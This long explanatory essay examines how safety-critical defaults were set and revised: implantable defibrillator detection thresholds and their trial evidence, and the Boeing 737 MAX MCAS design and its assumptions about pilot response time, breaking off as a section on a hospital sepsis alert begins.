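The most urgent danger is ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, quiver instead of pumping. It kills within minutes unless a shock stops it. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast but more orderly rhythm that also starts in the ventricles. It can turn into VF or stop by itself. The heart can also race for less dangerous reasons, such as exercise or supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

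An ICD tells these apart mainly by rate and duration. It measures the interval between beats; an interval of 333 milliseconds means 180 beats per minute. The doctor programs one or more heart rate ranges, called zones, and sets how long the heart rate must stay in each zone before the device acts. Some manufacturers express this duration in seconds and others in beats, such as 30 of the last 40 beats. Thirty beats take 10 seconds at 180 beats per minute and 6 seconds at 300.

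Many ICDs then apply further tests, called discriminators. For instance, a gradual rise in rate suggests exercise, and irregular intervals suggest atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers. But some VT is no faster than the heartbeat during exercise. The *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE expert consensus statement* (Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes every rate threshold as a compromise between missing slow VT and treating fast rhythms that are not VT.

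An ICD usually treats VT first with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heartbeat. This can interrupt the VT, usually without pain. If pacing fails, or if the rhythm is VF, the device charges and delivers a shock, which is painful if the patient is conscious.

### Why doctors wanted fast treatment

Until about 2010, ICDs typically waited only 2.8 to 5 seconds before they began pacing or charging. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022) summarises the old belief that preventing sudden death required low rate thresholds and short detection times, even if this meant more unnecessary shocks.

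There were good reasons to shock quickly at first. The earliest patients had all survived at least one cardiac arrest, so a fast rhythm in one of them was quite likely to be deadly. Experiments had shown that the longer ventricular fibrillation (VF) lasts, the more energy it takes to stop, and early devices already used a type of shock that needed more energy. Doctors also worried that the device would fail to detect VF.

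Then doctors began implanting ICDs in people who had weak hearts but had never had a dangerous rhythm, a use called primary prevention. Deadly rhythms were rarer in this group, so a larger share of treatments was unnecessary even though the detector worked as before. Early ICDs did not store recordings of the heart's signals, so doctors had little way to tell which rhythm a shock had treated.

Once devices kept recordings, researchers could see the size of the problem. Among nearly 200,000 ICD patients in ordinary care, 14% received a shock, necessary or not, within a year and 38% within five years. Ursaru, Costache and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* that atrial fibrillation and other supraventricular rhythms caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in MADIT-II, one of the trials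 that had established ICDs for primary prevention. They also report that patients in the trial who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death.

Cardiologists call a treatment inappropriate if it was a false activation, given for a rhythm that was neither VT nor VF. Treating a real VT that was about to stop on its own counts as appropriate, although the patient did not need it. Changes to the settings could reduce both inappropriate and unneeded treatments.

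### PREPARE and its historical controls

The PREPARE study tested longer waits in 700 primary-prevention patients. Their ICDs acted only when 30 of 40 beats were fast, which takes at least 9 seconds at 200 beats per minute. In the comparison group, more than half of the devices needed only 12 of 16 beats, or about 3.6 seconds, and the rest needed 18 of 24.

In the first year, 9% of PREPARE patients received a shock, against 17% of the comparison group. Longer detection did not increase fainting from abnormal rhythms or the number of untreated episodes of sustained ventricular tachycardia (VT). The combined rate of shocks, fainting and untreated sustained VT fell from 0.69 to 0.26 events per patient per year.

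However, the comparison patients came from earlier trials, so better drugs or healthier patients could account for part of the difference. The PREPARE settings also used discriminators and had the device try pacing before a shock, so we can't tell how much the longer wait contributed. A randomized trial could remove the first problem by giving similar patients different settings at the same time.

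### The three settings in MADIT-RIT

MADIT-RIT did this with 1,500 primary-prevention patients at 98 centres, following them for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, an ICD manufacturer, paid for the trial. The percentages in the table come from *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming*, the American College of Cardiology's summary of the results. The death counts are calculated from published percentages and the trial's total of 71 deaths. A hazard ratio of 0.21 means the event's rate was 79% lower than under conventional settings.

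| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Delay at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | no treatment | 60 s |
| Delay at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Delay at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Patients with appropriate therapy | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| Hazard ratio, first inappropriate therapy (95% interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
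| Deaths | about 34 | about 16 | about 21 |
| Hazard ratio, death (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Suppose a patient's heart races at 180 beats per minute for 20 seconds and then returns to normal. The device needs about 2.7 seconds to register eight fast beats, and then its programmed delay begins. Under the conventional setting, it starts treatment after about 5.2 seconds. Under the delayed setting, it would start after about 63 seconds, but the rhythm has returned to normal by then. Under the high-rate setting, it never treats a rhythm of 180 beats per minute, however long it lasts.

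The two newer settings therefore carry different risks. The delayed setting treats a sustained VT at 180 beats per minute after a minute, while the high-rate setting does not treat it at all. At 210 beats per minute, the high-rate setting acts sooner, after about 5 seconds compared with about 14 for the delayed setting.

Appropriate therapies also fell by half or more, although random assignment should have given the three groups similar numbers of dangerous rhythms. (Wilkoff and colleagues give lower figures, 22% under conventional and 9% under high-rate settings, but an equally large drop.) Many of the VTs that conventional devices treated must have been tolerable or would have stopped unaided, since neither fainting nor deaths increased when the devices gave less therapy. This contradicted the old assumption more directly than the fall in inappropriate therapy, which doctors had expected.

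### Whether the shocks caused the deaths

The MADIT-II result is consistent with two explanations. A shock may injure heart muscle, in which case fewer shocks might mean fewer deaths. But people with failing hearts also have more abnormal rhythms, so a shock may instead be a sign that the patient was already more likely to die.

In a later analysis of MADIT-RIT, the risk of death was 2.61 times as high after inappropriate therapy (95% interval 1.28 to 5.31) and 6.32 times as high after an appropriate shock (3.13 to 12.75). Severe heart disease is a more plausible explanation for much of the sixfold increase than the appropriate shocks themselves, some of which stopped rhythms that would have killed the patient.

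Patients who received only appropriate pacing had no added risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.02. Because they also had VT, this is weak evidence that the shock, rather than the rhythm, does the damage. It is weak because VT that pacing can stop is probably a milder form of the disease, and because the 95% interval, from 0.36 to 2.88, is consistent with almost a tripling of risk.

Illness cannot so easily explain the difference in deaths between the groups, because the settings were assigned at random. Inappropriate shocks cannot easily explain it either. Wilkoff and colleagues report these shocks in 4% of the conventional group and 2% of the high-rate group, or about 21 people and 10. The conventional group therefore had about 11 more people shocked but 18 more deaths. The shock count may leave out patients who received pacing first and a shock later, but even so, shocks would have had to be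 extraordinarily lethal to explain the whole difference.

Most of the inappropriate therapy in the conventional group was pacing, which can occasionally turn a tolerable rhythm into a deadly one. Chance may also have contributed to the difference in deaths. With only 71 deaths, the true reduction under the high-rate setting could be anywhere from 15% to 76%, and the interval for the delayed setting includes no effect. The two results are not independent, because both use the same 514 conventional patients for comparison. A few extra deaths by chance in that group would make both new settings look better than they are.

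Other randomized trials support the same conclusion, but less strongly. PROVIDE, with 1,670 patients, found a hazard ratio for death of 0.70 (0.50 to 0.98). ADVANCE III, with 1,902 patients, found 37% fewer ICD therapies overall but no significant difference in deaths. Devices in its control group already waited about 5.4 seconds at 200 beats per minute, compared with 3.4 seconds in MADIT-RIT, which left less to improve. A pooled analysis of six studies, including PREPARE, found a 30% reduction in deaths.

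Doctors could act on these results without knowing what caused them. In the kinds of patients and devices tested, waiting longer before treating was at least as safe as treating at once, and it spared many people unnecessary treatment. There is reasonable evidence that waiting longer also saves lives, but much less evidence that it does so by preventing shocks.

### Changing devices already in patients

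In November 2015, four international societies of heart-rhythm specialists issued guidance based on the trial results. For primary prevention, they recommended treating only rhythms above a threshold between 185 and 200 beats per minute, and using long detection times by default. They urged doctors to program these values themselves rather than rely on the manufacturer's settings.

Reprogramming an ICD requires no surgery, so this correction could have reached the installed base much faster than new airbags did. In practice, few existing patients benefited. Martini and colleagues cite an analysis of ICDs implanted before the publication of MADIT-RIT. Doctors reprogrammed 64% of them within the next 20 months, but gave only 2% the high-rate or delayed settings from the trial. This may be because doctors saw no need to alter a device until it had delivered an inappropriate shock.

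Martini and colleagues tried to remove that discretion. Their clinic in Wisconsin chose one set of thresholds for each manufacturer's devices and applied it to every eligible patient, including those with older ICDs. None of 193 patients then received inappropriate therapy, compared with six of 254 in an earlier group. Death rates were similar in the two groups. The numbers were small and almost all patients were male veterans, so the main achievement was that every eligible device got the new settings.

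Newer devices often still have the old settings. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found that 68.7% of 1,815 primary-prevention ICDs that European patients received between 2018 and 2022 did not meet the restrictive standard, and about a third could treat rhythms of 180 beats per minute or slower. Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* that doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan mostly started from the manufacturers' defaults until November 2021. In their matched comparison, 11% of patients with the recommended settings received any therapy, against 33% of the others. Inappropriate shocks did not fall, but only five patients in total had them.

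Children need different thresholds because their hearts can beat much faster during exercise. For *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026), Bjeloševič, Olejník and colleagues followed all 49 children who received an ICD at Slovakia's national centre from 2012 to 2025. Eleven of them (22%) received inappropriate shocks, some after exercise alone. In 2013 and 2014 the centre raised the threshold for VF to 220–230 beats per minute, and later to 230–250. It also lengthened detection times and stopped treating VT in children with certain inherited rhythm disorders.

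Bjeloševič and colleagues report that inappropriate shocks then fell rapidly and that the devices still detected life-threatening rhythms, but they give no figures for before and after the change. The centre implanted a median of two or three new devices a year, so very few children in the study can have had the old settings. The results are encouraging, but they cannot establish how much the new thresholds helped.

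### Dangerous rhythms that went untreated

A higher threshold also leaves less room for errors in measuring the heartbeat. During VF the electrical signals vary in size, and an ICD may fail to register the small ones. Each missed signal makes two short intervals look like one long interval, so the device underestimates the heart rate. The measured rate can then fall below a threshold of 200 beats per minute even when the actual rate is 300.

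In *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017), Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues collected ten cases from 2015 to 2017 in which an implantable defibrillator (ICD) was working normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation (VF) in time. Five patients died of untreated VF, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and one received a late shock from the ICD. In nine of the ten cases, the rhythm had not met the ICD's programmed criteria.

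One of them was a 66-year-old man whose ICD had stopped an episode of VF two months earlier. It detected VF again and began to charge, but then missed enough small signals that it classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage. His slowest treatment zone began at 190 beats per minute. Thøgersen and colleagues concluded that the ICD would have delivered the shock if the zone had begun at 180, the value tested in a trial of that manufacturer's devices.

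The 190 setting followed the 2015 guidance, as did the thresholds of seven of the nine patients whose rhythms fell outside the criteria. But no trial had tested those thresholds in the brands of ICD these patients had. The committee had relied on evidence from one company's devices and assumed the settings would be safe in others that filter signals and count beats differently. One manufacturer's ICDs, for example, require an unbroken run of fast beats in the VT zone, so a single missed signal resets the count to zero. An 87-year-old man died after this happened repeatedly, even though his VT zone started at only 150 beats per minute.

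Ten selected cases cannot show how often this happens. Thøgersen and colleagues calculated that untreated VF despite recommended programming accounted for 11% of all deaths and 56% of sudden deaths in the period they studied. These percentages are shares of deaths, not of patients, and they leave out patients who avoided harm because their ICD waited before delivering therapy.

The Heart Rhythm Society (2019) announced revised settings for each manufacturer's devices that May. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (2020), Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues acknowledged that some patients had come to harm with the recommended settings and said they had changed the settings to make this less likely. They also argued that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They pointed out that doctors document untreated VF in detail,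 while patients who are spared an unnecessary shock never know it.

This is a sound argument for keeping the general policy, because the trials counted deaths from every cause, including any caused by waiting too long, and found no increase. The argument is weaker for the specific values that Thøgersen and colleagues had criticised, because the trials had not tested those values in those devices. The four people who wrote the update had also led the committee that wrote the original guidance.

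Even a well-chosen threshold can later become wrong for a patient. Drugs that suppress abnormal rhythms may also slow them. In one patient in Hokkaido, a new drug slowed a ventricular tachycardia below the threshold, so the defibrillator did not treat it. Wilkoff and colleagues had advised doctors to leave a wider margin when starting such drugs.

More recent evidence suggests that doctors overlook some of these failures. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from Barts Heart Centre in London, notes that reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of untreated rhythms rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. Barts had found no undetected dangerous rhythms in 849 patients followed for about 20 months, and kept similar settings for its more than 4,000 ICD patients. Staff later found recordings from six patients who had died without the shocks they needed.

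The two findings are compatible, because seeing no cases among 849 patients is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.35%, or 14 in 4,000. Hospitals also rarely examine an ICD after its owner dies, so they could miss failures of this kind. In the MADIT-CRT trial, investigators retrieved the records of 24 patients who had died suddenly. Four of the devices had failed to shock, and in two other patients the ICD's own pacing had caused the fatal rhythm.

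The same gap in the records affects the evidence for even higher thresholds. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. No deaths were attributed to the settings, but that is reassuring only if someone checked the devices of the patients who died.

Doctors have proposed retrieving the data remotely within a day or two of every death, before later recordings overwrite it. Better detection could also catch more VF without lowering the threshold for everyone. Abbott, for instance, has added an algorithm that looks for signs of VF that the ordinary count has missed.

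### Treated rhythms and lives saved

Some patients wear a defibrillator in a vest for a few months while doctors decide whether they need an implant. The vest shocks the patient if a dangerous rhythm persists, unless the patient presses buttons to prevent the shock. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) object to counting each correct shock from such a vest as a life saved.

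Their best evidence comes from patients who pressed the vest's buttons to stop a shock. In a European registry of 781 patients, 22 cancelled a total of 47 impending shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of those episodes, in 12 patients, were real, sustained VTs. All 12 patients were conscious and well enough to press a button during VT. If they hadn't pressed it, anyone who counted correct shocks as lives saved would have included them.

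A correct shock may also fail to save the patient for long. In VEST, a randomized trial in people who had recently had a heart attack, 20 of the 1,524 patients assigned a vest received a correct shock, and 14 of them were alive at 90 days. DINAMIT, an earlier trial, tested implanted devices in 674 patients who had also had a recent heart attack. Abnormal rhythms killed 12 patients with an ICD and 29 without one. Total deaths were almost the same, however, because more ICD patients died of other causes.

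MADIT-II and another large trial showed that ICDs prolong life in suitable patients, and some of the 14 survivors in VEST would probably have died without the vest. De Sensi and colleagues argue that only comparing deaths in similar groups can show how many. Counts of treated rhythms are particularly misleading when doctors compare settings. In MADIT-RIT, the devices with conventional settings recorded by far the most correct treatments, but the patients who carried them had the most deaths.

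## The Boeing 737 MAX and the expected pilot response

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of the 737 airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had foreseen that the software might activate by mistake, but considered the danger acceptable because it expected pilots to respond correctly within about four seconds.

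### What MCAS was for

The software is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA (2020), Boeing added it because the MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward, which affects how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Without MCAS, a pilot who pulls back on the control column at a high angle of attack feels less resistance than US regulations require. Airliners rarely fly at such angles except in a very tight turn or near a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

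MCAS restores the resistance by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They do this with electric switches on the control wheel. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough towards nose-down, the elevator can no longer hold the nose up.

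As first delivered, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took just over nine seconds.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA convened with NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing originally planned a milder version of MCAS that worked only at high speed, where a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it had to move the stabilizer further.

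### One faulty sensor and more than 20 activations

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses flight recorder data to describe the Indonesian accident, Lion Air flight 610. The left sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's column began to shake, warning of an impending stall. The left airspeed and altitude displays read lower than the right ones. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed.

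When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose back up with the switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

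MCAS could activate repeatedly because the pilots' trim inputs reset it. When a pilot used the trim switches and released them, the software treated the activation as finished. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS started a new one. The cycle would stop once the nose had come down far enough if the sensor was working, but if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, it could continue for as long as the pilots kept trimming.

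Each activation also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the speed of the pilots' electric trim with flaps retracted as 0.2 degrees per second, slower than MCAS. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch for 12.5 seconds to undo a full activation. A pilot who held it for eight seconds would remove only 1.6 of the 2.5 degrees, and after three such activations and corrections the stabilizer would be 2.7 degrees further nose-down than at the start.

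### What the safety assessment took for granted

Manufacturers put each possible failure into one of four classes: minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how much protection the design must have. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The NTSB lists four assumptions behind this classification:

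- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

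The expected response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The delay was meant to stop test pilots, who know which fault is coming, from correcting it unrealistically fast. The Joint Authorities found that manufacturers seemed to use the same four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

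The panel found no studies that supported the four-second response time. The three-second reaction time appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. In FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise a malfunction. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

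Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a failed sensor. The control column therefore didn't shake, and no airspeed or altitude warnings appeared. Pilots in the test had only the stabilizer problem to deal with, whereas those on the accident flights faced several apparent problems and warnings that pointed them to other checklists.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no more dangerous than a single one, because the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. Much of the safety case therefore depended on the third assumption. A small shortfall in trim after one activation is harmless, but shortfalls from repeated activations add up.

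Accounts of Boeing's simulator tests differ. According to AirlineRatings' summary of the Indonesian final report, Boeing did not test repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of movement. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator assessments included MCAS's maximum movement, and that pilots had re-evaluated the hazards after the 2016 change. However, the Joint Authorities found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the one with only high-speed values.

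Boeing treated a failure of MCAS outside the normal range of flight as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It met this limit by multiplying the probability of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying outside that range. The system itself could therefore have a failure probability as high as one in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

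Boeing also wrongly assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. In early 2016, Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from a draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand the system either.

The Lion Air crash had several causes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine linked findings, which AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) groups under faulty design, poor pilot performance and maintenance lapses. Better repair work or crew coordination might well have prevented the accident. But an airliner has to tolerate some bad repairs and confused pilots, and the assessment of MCAS allowed for very little confusion.

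### A directive that relied on the same pilots

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service. It described the signs of a false activation, including repeated nose-down trim and increasing force on the column, and required pilots to follow the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", one that moves when it shouldn't. They had to set two cutout switches to CUTOUT, which disconnects the stabilizer's electric motor, and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

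The FAA based its confidence largely on the same aircraft's previous flight, when a different Lion Air crew had faced the same sensor error, used the cutout switches and reached their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could identify and handle it using existing procedures.

That was too much to infer from one successful recovery, which gave little indication of how many other crews would recover. The FAA knew of two crews that had met the fault, and one of them had crashed. Even the successful crew had not behaved as Boeing assumed. They used the cutout switches only after several activations, then switched the motor back on and saw the problem return before leaving it off.

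The directive gave pilots information they had lacked, which should have helped them recognise the fault, but it did not silence the other warnings or stop MCAS from activating again. Safety still depended on pilots finding the right procedure under pressure, and the crash had cast doubt on whether they would.

An earlier directive also gave reason to doubt that pilots would respond as expected. After a Helios Airways flight crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. The Joint Authorities recount that an FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew left their masks off. After more such reports, the FAA required crews to discuss the warning before the first flight of the day. The panel suggested similar briefings whenever a fatal accident leads to a new pilot procedure.

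### The estimate of 15 more crashes

FlightGlobal reported that the FAA completed a formal risk estimate on 3 December 2018. The agency used a method that its *TARAM Handbook* prescribes for safety problems in airliners already in service. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports an estimate of 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, if nobody corrected the problem.

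This works out to about one crash every three years, but the risk over a few months, with far fewer aircraft in service, looks much smaller. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 45 years, the estimate would mean one fatal accident per 14,000 aircraft-years, and a fleet of 400 would have about a 3% chance of a crash in a year. If the fleet averaged half its full size over the 45 years, that chance would be about 6%.

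The FAA regarded the directive as an interim measure and had told Boeing to change the software. It normally compares the risk expected before a correction with the level it permits. The short wait for new software probably made continued flight look acceptable, although the lifetime estimate was alarming.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House of Representatives' transportation committee, asked in December 2019 why the FAA had not grounded the fleet after this analysis. He said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) also reports his statement that the FAA had concluded 99 out of 100 crews could comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. This was more time than Boeing's four seconds, but events so far gave little support for the 99% figure. If half of all crews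 failed instead of one in 100, the same sensor fault would cause 50 times as many crashes.

The Joint Authorities argued that a second fatal accident from the same cause is far worse than the first. They suggested cutting the permitted risk after such an accident to 10–25% of its usual level. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with that panel.

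### Why the cutout switches did not save the second flight

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's column began to shake, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed it partway back. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft remained out of trim from the first.

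The NTSB reports that the crew then discussed the cutout switches, and that the recorder data are consistent with the crew using them. This was the directive's central step, and it stopped MCAS. But it also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the pilots' easiest way to bring the nose back up. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

Pilots could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities found that the force needed to turn it rises with airspeed and with how far the stabilizer is out of trim. A crew that used the cutout switches before trimming might face a wheel that was very hard to turn, whereas trimming first would make the aircraft easy to hold. The panel wanted the procedure to emphasize trimming first more strongly, and found that the training course did not teach pilots how airspeed affected the force. The wheel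 in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up electric trim movements, which suggests that someone had turned the cutout switches back on. The crew may have wanted the electric motor because they could not trim by hand. Five seconds after these movements, MCAS activated again and the nose went down.

Pulling back on the control column, another natural response, did not stop MCAS. On the 737, this normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim through a switch beneath the column, but MCAS had to bypass that switch because it was designed to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop the stabilizer with an override, but they had to diagnose the fault first.

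Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise continuous unwanted trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS paused whenever they used the trim switches, so its movements were intermittent. The original checklist did not make this problem easy to diagnose. The 2020 revision covers any stabilizer movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, whether continuous or not.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and wreckage linked the two accidents. Grounding is an unusually safe way to withdraw a system, because passengers can usually travel on another aircraft. It was expensive and caused many cancellations, but it did not remove a protection that anyone depended on.

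### The redesign of November 2020

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. It now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. This replaced the old assumption with a condition that the design had to meet. MCAS stayed because the aircraft would not comply with the handling rules without it or a comparable system.

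The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights, about 20 and 59 degrees, were far above this limit. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because working sensors can disagree slightly, as a result of mechanical tolerances and uneven airflow around the fuselage, and a much smaller limit would disable MCAS unnecessarily. A much larger limit would let MCAS act on bad data.

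A second filter handles fluctuating readings. At each step, the software compares the two sensor readings with its own previous result and uses the middle value. If the previous result was 3 degrees and one sensor reads 3 while the other briefly reads 7, the result stays at 3.

The comparison disables MCAS in cases where it might otherwise activate falsely. This is an improvement as long as the aircraft remains safe without MCAS. In a limited simulator session, the Joint Authorities saw nothing unsafe in tight, high-speed turns with MCAS off. But they asked the FAA to consider warning crews about the smaller safety margins, because Boeing had tested flight without the speed-trim system over only a limited range.

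MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. If a pilot uses the trim switches, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can add no more than what remains of the original movement. It resets only when the measured angle falls well below the threshold, so a sensor stuck at a high reading can no longer activate it repeatedly.

The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. It compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS if the difference becomes too large. This happens while the elevator can still control the aircraft, so pilots can stay level using the column alone. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect this limit to be reached, but the limit protects against faults those changes miss.

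If the aircraft's computers recognise an electrical failure in one of the two sensors, MCAS continues to operate using the other. A second failure on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable, could still trigger MCAS, but it would activate only once and move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees.

The review of MCAS also found that a rare fault inside one flight control computer could move the stabilizer, and the pilots would have had to react in time. Boeing added a monitor that makes each of the two computers check the other's trim commands and shut off any that are wrong. It also rerouted wiring that did not meet the separation rules. Finally, Boeing enabled a warning on every MAX for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, which had worked only for airlines that bought an optional display.

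Pilots got eight new or revised procedures, and every US airline pilot had to complete training on the ground and in flight before flying the modified aircraft. This time the regulators tested the procedures and training with airline crews from several countries. The Joint Authorities had criticised the earlier reliance on Boeing's test pilots and FAA pilots, who did not represent the pilots who would fly the MAX.

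No MAX could fly commercially in the US until its owner had installed the changes, so the correction reached the whole US fleet, unlike the corrections to airbags and defibrillators. The best evidence that it works comes from its logic and from simulated failures, since the new software would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights. A safe service record takes much longer to become convincing, because even the unmodified fleet would have gone about three years between crashes, by the FAA's estimate.

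### Rules for assumptions about pilots

The redesign corrected one system, but manufacturers had used the same assumptions for others. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), said there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what happened in the two accidents. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a failure, and to develop tested methods for checking how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpits to show pilots which action matters most.

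Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act ordered the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner to assess its safety using realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. In August 2024 the FAA adopted a broader system safety rule, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

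"Realistic" is better than an unexplained four seconds, but it specifies neither a response time nor a way to measure one. The Joint Authorities had wanted manufacturers to justify a response time for each failure, taking into account all the alarms it sets off, and test pilots to wait that long before reacting. They also wanted engineers to remove hazards through design before relying on pilots. Boeing's own instructions already called for this order, but the panel found that the company had not followed it for MCAS.

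The ban on catastrophic single failures has a similar weakness. A single sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing had classed the result as "major" because it expected pilots to intervene. The ban would not have applied unless someone had first challenged that expectation. The panel therefore recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, and ask whether it could become catastrophic if the crew did not respond as expected.

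## A hospital sepsis alert that did worse in use than in development

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff.

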